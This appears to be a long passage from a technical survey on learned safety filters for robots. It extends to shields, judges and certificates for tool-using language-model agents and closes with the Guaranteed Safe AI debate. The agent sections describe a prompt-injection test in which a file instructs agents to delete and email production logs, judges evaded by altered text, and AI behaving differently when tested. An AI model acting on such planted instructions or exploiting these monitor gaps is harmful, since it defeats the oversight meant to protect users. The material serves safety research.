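$V(z)$ is the lowest score the robot will reach from now on if it takes the best possible actions. If $V(z)$ is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. A *latent safety filter* uses the world model to predict the result of each proposed action. If the predicted value is too low, the filter substitutes the action that keeps $V$ highest.

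Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced this design in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Solving for $V$ exactly is infeasible when the latent state has hundreds of dimensions or more, so they approximated it by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Working from images and the car's heading, the filter misjudged 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a filter that received the true state. Of 250 starting states in which safety was possible, it kept the car safe in 240. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%. In one recorded sequence, $V$ turned negative at step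 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

Nakamura and colleagues then used a real arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the sweets spilled. A controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four runs, and in three of those only a single Skittle fell. The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from some M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder generalised to the new bags but the learned dynamics did not. They claim no formal guarantee, because the world model, the failure score and the value function may all contain errors.

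### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

The filter can also fail because the model predicts a safe outcome where it has no data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the model's training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain danger zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image.

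Their remedy counts uncertain predictions as failures. They trained several networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the networks disagreed, excluding the randomness that each network already expects. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the transition like a spill or a collision and steers away from it in advance. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions.

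| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The improved filter overrode 38% of the controller's actions, compared with 7% for the older one. Seo and colleagues set its threshold by conformal prediction, using calibration data that contained only familiar transitions. The resulting guarantee therefore limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the filter misses unfamiliar ones.

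Several networks can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on ordinary driving and then added a slippery patch on which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter instead compares each prediction with the encoding of the next image. It uses the worst value of $V$ in a ball around the prediction and enlarges the ball after large errors. With this filter, the car avoided the obstacle.

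Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on recordings of a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received images ten steps late, the strongest rival filter rescued half as many failing runs as theirs. However, their filter reacts only after an error has happened, so it may be too late to recover by the time the first large error occurs. Its guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the ball's radius, averaged over a run. With the settings they used for a simulated arm, the theorem would allow the error to exceed the radius at up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and these could be the dangerous steps.

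### Dangers that the camera cannot see

None of these signals helps if the images don't show the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, simulated a vehicle that could drive onto a hot plate but had to leave before it overheated. Its camera showed burn damage only after it had left the plate. The filter therefore learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it burned but no failure appeared in the images. When the model also received infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

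In a real-world version, an arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With a model trained only on colour images, the filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, because the model wrongly predicted that lifting it would lead to a failure. Kim and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, using only colour images during the test. The model still couldn't estimate the wax's temperature exactly, so the filter often lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

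This problem was hard to detect from the usual accuracy figures. A simple classifier using the colour images separated safe from unsafe moments with 87% accuracy, counting both classes equally. But Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was safe, compared with 80% for infrared.

### Tubes in latent space

Latent safety filters approximate a value function and rely on its errors being small. Nath and colleagues instead calculate a tube around the planned latent trajectory. Their latent state is small enough to make this calculation feasible. In the cube and rope tasks it contains 24 numbers, 12 for the current image and 12 for the change since the previous one, whereas the Skittles model used 98,304.

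They begin with recorded prediction errors $e$ and enclose them in an ellipsoid:

$$\mathcal{E}(s,u) = \{e : e^\top \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e \le q\}.$$

The latent state $s$ includes the change since the last image. The matrix $\Sigma$ stretches the ellipsoid in directions where the model tends to be less accurate. Conformal prediction sets the scale $q$ so that a new error lies inside the ellipsoid with probability at least $1-\delta/T$. By the union bound, all $T$ errors in a plan lie inside their ellipsoids with probability at least $1-\delta$.

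To turn these ellipsoids into a tube, the planner approximates the learned dynamics by a linear system near the plan. If $p_k$ is the deviation from the planned latent state, $r_k$ the deviation from the planned action and $w_k$ any vector of length at most 1, then

$$p_{k+1} = A_k p_k + B_k r_k + E_k w_k.$$

The matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ contain the slopes of $f$ at the planned point, and $E_k$ stretches a unit ball into the error ellipsoid. System level synthesis chooses the plan and the feedback together, so the planner can include corrections that keep the tube narrow.

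The robot also has to know which latent states are acceptable. Nath and colleagues trained a *constraint checker* $c$ on images labelled as breaking or respecting the limit, with higher scores for safer images. They then found a threshold $\eta$ that few held-out images of violations exceed. The planner requires

$$c(\bar z_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k,$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the planned latent state, without the change since the last image, and $\tau_k$ is the most that the score could fall within the tube, according to the linear approximation. If $\eta = 0.3$ and the score could fall by 0.5, the planned state needs a score of at least 0.8.

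Finally, the whole tube must stay inside another ellipsoid, which contains about 90% of the calibration states. This keeps the plan near the training data, where the error bounds are most credible. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the latent state and actions then stay in their tubes for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Nath and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In the cube task, an arm had to carry a cube to its goal while keeping the gripper below 9 cm. In the rope task, two arms had to move a rope past a hump without touching it. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the constraint, followed by the share that also reached the goal.

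| Method | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes, checker and data limit | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Checker and data limit, no tubes | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Checker only | 25% / 22% | 78% / 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| No safety constraint | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The tubes account for most of the improvement and add less than a tenth of a second of planning time per step. The data limit alone made no consistent difference. With about 35 runs per method, the gaps between the second and third rows may be due to chance. Even if all 35 runs are safe, we can be 95% confident only that the true safety rate is at least 92%. A third task, with the two-jointed arm, showed little difference between the methods because the planner succeeded in 97% of runs without tubes and the latent safety filter succeeded in every run.

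### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that errors during use are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The paper's main text describes the calibration data as held out, but they come from the same expert runs as the training data, according to the appendix. If the model trained on any of the same transitions, its errors on them are probably smaller than on new ones.

The planner may also behave differently from the expert. In the cube task, Nath and colleagues note that training left the arm with a tendency to lift the cube, while the constraint forces it to stay low. The data limit excludes distant states, but the planner can still visit the remaining states in different proportions from the expert or combine them with unusual actions. A new controller can make a calibrated bound fail in every run, as happened with the system that moved opposite to its model's prediction.

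Even with exchangeable errors, the guarantee is weak. Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure probability at 10% for the cube and 40% for the rope. For a ten-step plan in the rope task, the theorem therefore guarantees at best a 60% probability of containment. In the tests, the rope always stayed clear of the hump.

The guarantee also covers only a single plan, but the robot makes a new one after every step. If each step in the cube task is allowed a 1% chance of failure, the union bound on the probability of failure over 100 steps is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The planning problem also has no terminal set, so the planner may find no acceptable plan at the next step.

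Another gap comes from the linear approximation. Suppose $f(s) = s^2$ and the plan is at $s = 1$, where the slope is 2. A deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.21, but the linear system predicts 0.20. A deviation of 0.2 grows to 0.44 instead of 0.40, so doubling the deviation quadruples the approximation error. The calibrated ellipsoids measure the difference between $f$ and the recorded transitions, and they don't include this error. The theorem assumes that the controller works for the linear system, but its proof applies the result to the nonlinear one. Adding a bound on the approximation error to each ellipsoid could close the gap, but it would widen the tube.

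The theorem doesn't cover the constraint checker, which has its own statistical guarantee. If a new image of a violation comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability that the checker classifies it as safe is at most the chosen level. But a planner selects states by optimizing, not at random. If the checker wrongly approves 1% of unsafe states and the route that best meets the planner's objective goes through them, the planner may choose that route every time. A tube also contains vectors that don't correspond to any image, and calibration on images doesn't test the checker on those.

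The checker's labels came from a simulator, where the positions of the gripper and the rope are known. On a real robot, somebody would have to label the images or measure the positions. Nath and colleagues also controlled a rope with two real arms, but without the tubes or the safety constraint.

### When safe and unsafe states look the same

Even if all these assumptions hold and the latent state never leaves its tube, the robot may still have an accident, because one latent state can represent several true states. For example, if the cart's encoder rounds position to the nearest half metre, 9.8 m and 10.2 m have the same latent state, although the first is safe and the second is past the limit.

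*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a short proof that information lost in encoding can cause a safety filter to make errors. If the encoder maps two states to the same latent state, a filter that receives only the latent state and the proposed action must make the same decision in both. If the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong in one of them. A better classifier can't fix this, because the encoder has already discarded the difference.

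Mootz and colleagues tested how often this happens with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. The world model received camera images and the ball's position and speed. The maze also contained a block that was visible only in the images. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state never distinguished between the two scenes in a pair, rejecting the push in both scenes for 484 pairs and accepting it in both for the other 116.

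Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only slightly. A separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone worked much better.

| Latent state used by the filter | Pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
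| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

Conformal calibration set all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions, and all three met that target overall. However, the ordinary model's filter accepted 15% of the actions that would have hit the block. A calibrated constraint checker could hide a similar weakness, because its guarantee is also an average over all violations. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model, and another encoder might have kept the block in its representation.

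To transfer a latent guarantee to the real system, a designer needs extra safety margins. Mootz and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lutkus and colleagues, who allow for model error with a margin proportional to its size. A further margin, the *fibre defect*, allows for states that the encoder merges:

$$D(z) = \max_{x \text{ with latent state } z}\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big].$$

The function $h$ measures how safe a true state is, $x_z$ is a reference state for the latent state $z$, and the maximum covers every state the system can reach. For the cart with the rounding encoder, $h$ is the distance to the limit and $x_z$ is the rounded position. The true position can be 0.25 m closer to the wall than the rounded position, so the margin is 0.25 m. If the encoder ignored the cart's position, the margin would be as long as the track and the cart could never move.

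*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) examines when such a margin is finite. An encoder can safely discard a deviation that dies out by itself, but not one that grows without limit and makes the system less safe. The same distinction determines whether an agent can do without a faulty sensor. In an experiment with a cart on a track, the cart stayed on the track with 59 of 60 learned encoders. Of those 59, 29 were ordinary encoders, and none of them had a usable estimated safety bound. The other 30 were trained with an extra term for safety-relevant information, and 29 of them had a usable bound. The estimated fibre defect could be used to tell which encoders had a usable bound, but the size of the model error in latent space could not.

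Calculating the fibre defect requires the true state, which designers of world models often can't measure. Mootz and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only recorded transitions with safety labels. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculate the percentage of safe transitions that fall in the same cell as an unsafe one. This was 96–97% for the ordinary world model and 44–46% for the separate safety encoder. The measure depends on cell size and can't detect a danger that is absent from the recordings. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discarded, such as the block's position, but not a temperature that the camera never recorded.

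## Do they carry over to language-model agents that use tools?

A language-model agent reads a task as text and writes *tool calls*, such as a command to delete a file or send an email. Software carries out each call and returns the result as more text. This is a feedback loop with the language model as the controller, so parts of robust control apply to it. If an engineer can describe the dangers with a short list of yes-or-no facts, they can prove a limit on the probability of irreversible harm. The proof assumes that the software reads those facts correctly, which is hard to ensure when they concern the meaning of a text.

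### State, errors and safety in text

The state consists of the files, permissions, account balances and anything else that determines what a tool call will do. The agent observes only the text that its tools return. Mistaking a live database for a test copy is a perception error. The safe set contains every state in which no irreversible harm has happened.

A tube also needs a distance between states, and text does not provide a useful one. On many computers, the command "rm -r /home/ana/old" deletes one old folder, while "rm -r /home/ana /old", which differs by a single space, deletes all of Ana's files. Two emails can also contain the same request without sharing a word.

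There is no obvious error bound either. The cart's sensor is never off by more than 0.2 m, but a web page can contain any text, including instructions that an attacker planted to mislead the agent (*prompt injection*). The dynamics are also only partly known. A file system follows fixed rules, but nobody has equations for how a customer will react to an email.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) obtains a distance by treating the vectors inside the language model as the state. A learned classifier marks the safe region, and a control barrier function corrects the vectors as the model generates text. But the vectors encode text, so they have the same weakness as latent world models. They can fall in the safe region even when the agent is about to delete a live database.

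### A safety certificate for tool calls

The method in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) does not require a distance. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change. The list of answers is the state, so ten questions give at most 1,024 states. A filter called a *shield* specifies which tool calls the agent may make in each state. The HALT call, which hands control to a human, is always available.

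The proof makes four assumptions about the agent's environment:

- The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the call, whatever happened earlier (the *Markov* assumption).
- Harm is permanent, so the system never leaves an unsafe state.
- Halting is always possible and safe. This may fail halfway through a database upgrade, for example.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model made it.

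The engineer doesn't know the transition probabilities, so the method estimates them from logs of earlier runs. For each pair of state and call, the engineer lists every possible outcome, and the program counts how often each one occurred. Suppose there are $R$ pairs, and one of them has $k$ possible outcomes and $n$ records. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true probabilities $p$ and the recorded frequencies $\hat p$ satisfy

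$$\sum_{\text{outcomes}} |p - \hat p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}}$$

for all pairs at once. The engineer must fix $n$ before looking at the logs, because earlier outcomes influence which calls the agent makes later. If a pair has too few records, the method allows any probabilities for the listed outcomes.

Let $C(s,a)$ be the set of probabilities that remain possible for state $s$ and call $a$, and $D(s)$ the calls that the shield permits. The worst-case risk of harm with $j$ steps left is

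$$\bar V_j(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{j-1}(s').$$

The risk is 1 in unsafe states, 0 after halting, and 0 in all other states when no steps are left. The formula assumes that at every step the agent makes the worst permitted call and the true probabilities are the worst ones consistent with the logs. Baheri and Wei proved that, with confidence $1-\delta$, any controller that respects the shield causes harm within $T$ steps with probability at most $\bar V_T(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. A company can therefore replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

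Suppose a tool call can have a harmless or a harmful outcome, and all 4,000 recorded outcomes are harmless. With 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the right-hand side of the first formula is 0.064, so the true probability of harm could still be 3.2%. Over ten such calls, the risk could reach 28%. Lowering the limit on the ten-call risk to 5% would take almost 160,000 harmless records.

To keep the total risk within a chosen limit, a program forbids calls one at a time, favouring those whose removal reduces the risk most and affects the task least. The resulting shield may not be the least restrictive one, and a least restrictive shield may not exist. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of harm and be maximally permissive. Suppose the limit is 10% and a task offers two optional steps, each with a 6% risk.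 Either step is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of 11.6%. A shield that depends only on the current state has to forbid one of them, which also rules out the acceptable plan of taking only that step.

### Tests of the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. From 12,000 recorded runs, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2% over 16 steps, while the true worst case was 0.9%. They repeated the test on 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified limit.

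The second test used a simulated file system, with logs from a competent agent that never did anything dangerous. A certainty-equivalent shield, which treated the recorded frequencies as exact, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial controller then caused harm every time. The robust shield assumed the worst case for calls that the logs did not cover. It forbade 4.2% of state-call pairs, and the controller caused no harm.

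The robust shield also certified a risk of zero, to two decimal places. As the 4,000-record example shows, harmless records alone can't justify such a low figure. The figure also depends on the engineer's lists of possible outcomes, which include none that would let a permitted sequence of calls lead to harm. If a list omits a possible outcome, the guarantee fails.

Baheri and Wei then put small language models behind the same shield, without adjusting it. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, a file contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table gives the results without and with the shield.

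| Controller | Runs that ended in harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% |

The shield helped the 3-billion-parameter model complete tasks because, when a call was blocked, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. A refusal message helps only if the model responds to it sensibly, and *MENTOR* (2026), another shield for tool calls, found that small models may struggle to do so. It therefore also offers a version that changes the probabilities of the next token to steer the model away from forbidden calls as it writes them.

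The Markov assumption is harder to check. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state still depended on the previous one once the current state and call were known. When they deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of seven pairs. But the test can't prove that a list of facts is complete, because it covers only situations in the logs and only one step back.

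If earlier events can shift the outcome probabilities by up to $\eta$, the bound on risk over $T$ steps rises by at most $T\eta/2$. The largest shift the test measured on the grid was 0.14, no more than chance would produce. But a real shift of that size could add 112 percentage points to the bound over 16 steps, so the test is too imprecise to show that the extra risk is small.

### When the recorded facts are wrong

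The theorem assumes that the recorded facts are true. Software can check directly whether an agent has permission to write to a folder, but whether an email contains private data, or a customer has really agreed to a refund, is a matter of interpretation. If the system wrongly records that a user has confirmed a change, the shield permits calls that are safe only with confirmation. The mistake may not show up in the logs if the same system labelled them, much as a constant offset doesn't show up in the cart's readings.

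*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) separates facts that a program can read exactly from those that need a fallible judge, such as another language model. Conformal prediction can limit how often the judge misses a violation. If the limit is $\varepsilon/H$ for each of $H$ calls, the probability of harm during the whole task is at most $\varepsilon$. This bound holds only if the violations in deployment resemble those in the calibration data. If an attacker can raise the judge's miss rate by up to $\mu$ by altering the text it reads, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + H\mu$. With 20 calls and $\mu = 5\%$, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

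Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. With a 5% limit on missed attacks, the calibrated rule for every judge was to block everything. This probably reflects the amount of data more than the quality of the judges. Ray used half of the attacks, 17 or 18, for calibration, but a 5% limit requires at least 19. With a 10% limit, one judge missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

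In a separate test with a working agent, a strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. It blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25% to 18%. A gentler gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance. Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. In paired runs, the gentler gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when the gate was present.

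A shield can instead allow for misread facts by tracking a range of beliefs about the true state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) does this, using data to bound the probabilities of different perception errors. Its guarantee can weaken quickly over long tasks. The designer also needs examples with known true states, and the error probabilities must stay within the bounds during use, though an attacker has a strong incentive to push them outside.

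### Extracting a world model from a capable agent

Shields and tubes both need a model of the environment. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must already contain one. The paper proves that anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can extract this model.

In their theorem, a goal can require up to $d$ sub-goals in sequence, or offer a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-f$ times that of the best possible agent. If a transition has a true probability $P$, the extracted probability $\hat P$ satisfies

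$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(d-1)(1-f)}}.$$

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be that a certain call fails at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other that it fails more often. A competent agent tends to pursue the more likely goal, so its choice is evidence about the failure rate. Repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows the estimate. The method doesn't work on an agent that is competent only at achieving immediate results, because such an agent doesn't need a world model.

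The error bound is least useful for rare events, which often matter most for safety. When $f = 0.1$ and $d = 101$, the bound for a transition with a probability of 1% is 1.5 percentage points, so the extracted model might give that transition a probability of zero. Reducing the bound to 0.1 percentage points would require an agent competent at goals with about 22,000 sub-goals.

The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible harm such as the loss of a database without a backup. It requires the agent to observe the full state, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and observe only part of the state. An agent can have an accurate model of what each call does and still not know whether the database it is using is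 live. The result therefore concerns model error and gives no bound on perception error.

Richens and colleagues also extracted models from agents in a simulated environment with 20 states. The models' average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals, so the method may work beyond the theorem's assumptions. But a safety proof would need an error bound for each transition that could lead to harm. Extraction could still provide a first model where nobody can write one by hand, and the extracted models should become more accurate as agents become more capable.

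### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this general form for advanced AI. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. In Baheri and Wei's method, the world model is the set of possible transition probabilities, the specification is a limit on the risk of harm, and the verifier is the worst-case calculation.

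Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss serious failures and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their case only if a similarly reliable theory is possible for the environments where AI systems act.

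*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues more broadly that control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The paper divides AI systems into ten layers, from hardware to social institutions, and suggests control methods for each. Its main example treats a network's weights as the state of an LQG problem, with a single output score as the sensor reading. But if there is more than one weight, some changes to the weights don't affect the score. Random changes of this kind accumulate undetected, so the steady-state Kalman filter in the example doesn't exist. Perrier answers the objection that AI systems are too complex by noting that robust and stochastic control were developed for uncertain systems. But those methods still need a description of the uncertainty.

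Critics doubt that anyone can supply an adequate description. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof did not cover the landing. Dickson adds that predicting whether a new virus is harmful could require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Similarly, *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that when a system's own model can't represent the truth, its behaviour can pass verification and still be catastrophic.

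Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be a *sound over-approximation* rather than an exact description. Such a model includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. For example, a model can correctly specify that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Ammann also suggests proving safety over short periods and monitoring the system as it runs, switching to a cautious backup if observations contradict the model. Agustín Martínez Suñé, replying to Dickson, adds that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

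A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and argued that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The argument about monitoring is weak, because every guarantee in robust control depends on assumptions. Monitoring can reveal that some of these are false, though it misses errors that leave no trace in the observations. The objection about feasibility is stronger. In another comment, a reader asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. A model that allows for every possible human reaction would be sound, but a verifier using it might have to reject almost every message an agent could send.

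The largest programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has since moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it with £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to train specialised ones for verification. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids. The programme also cancelled a planned call for projects that control physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

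Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*. The plan moves £18 million from training AI models to verification tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also writes that countries are now less likely to agree in time to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". The critics' objection is weaker for software, because a program is already a formal object and a proof can refer to the code itself. Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs on a much larger scale, which would leave people to check the specifications and assumptions behind them.
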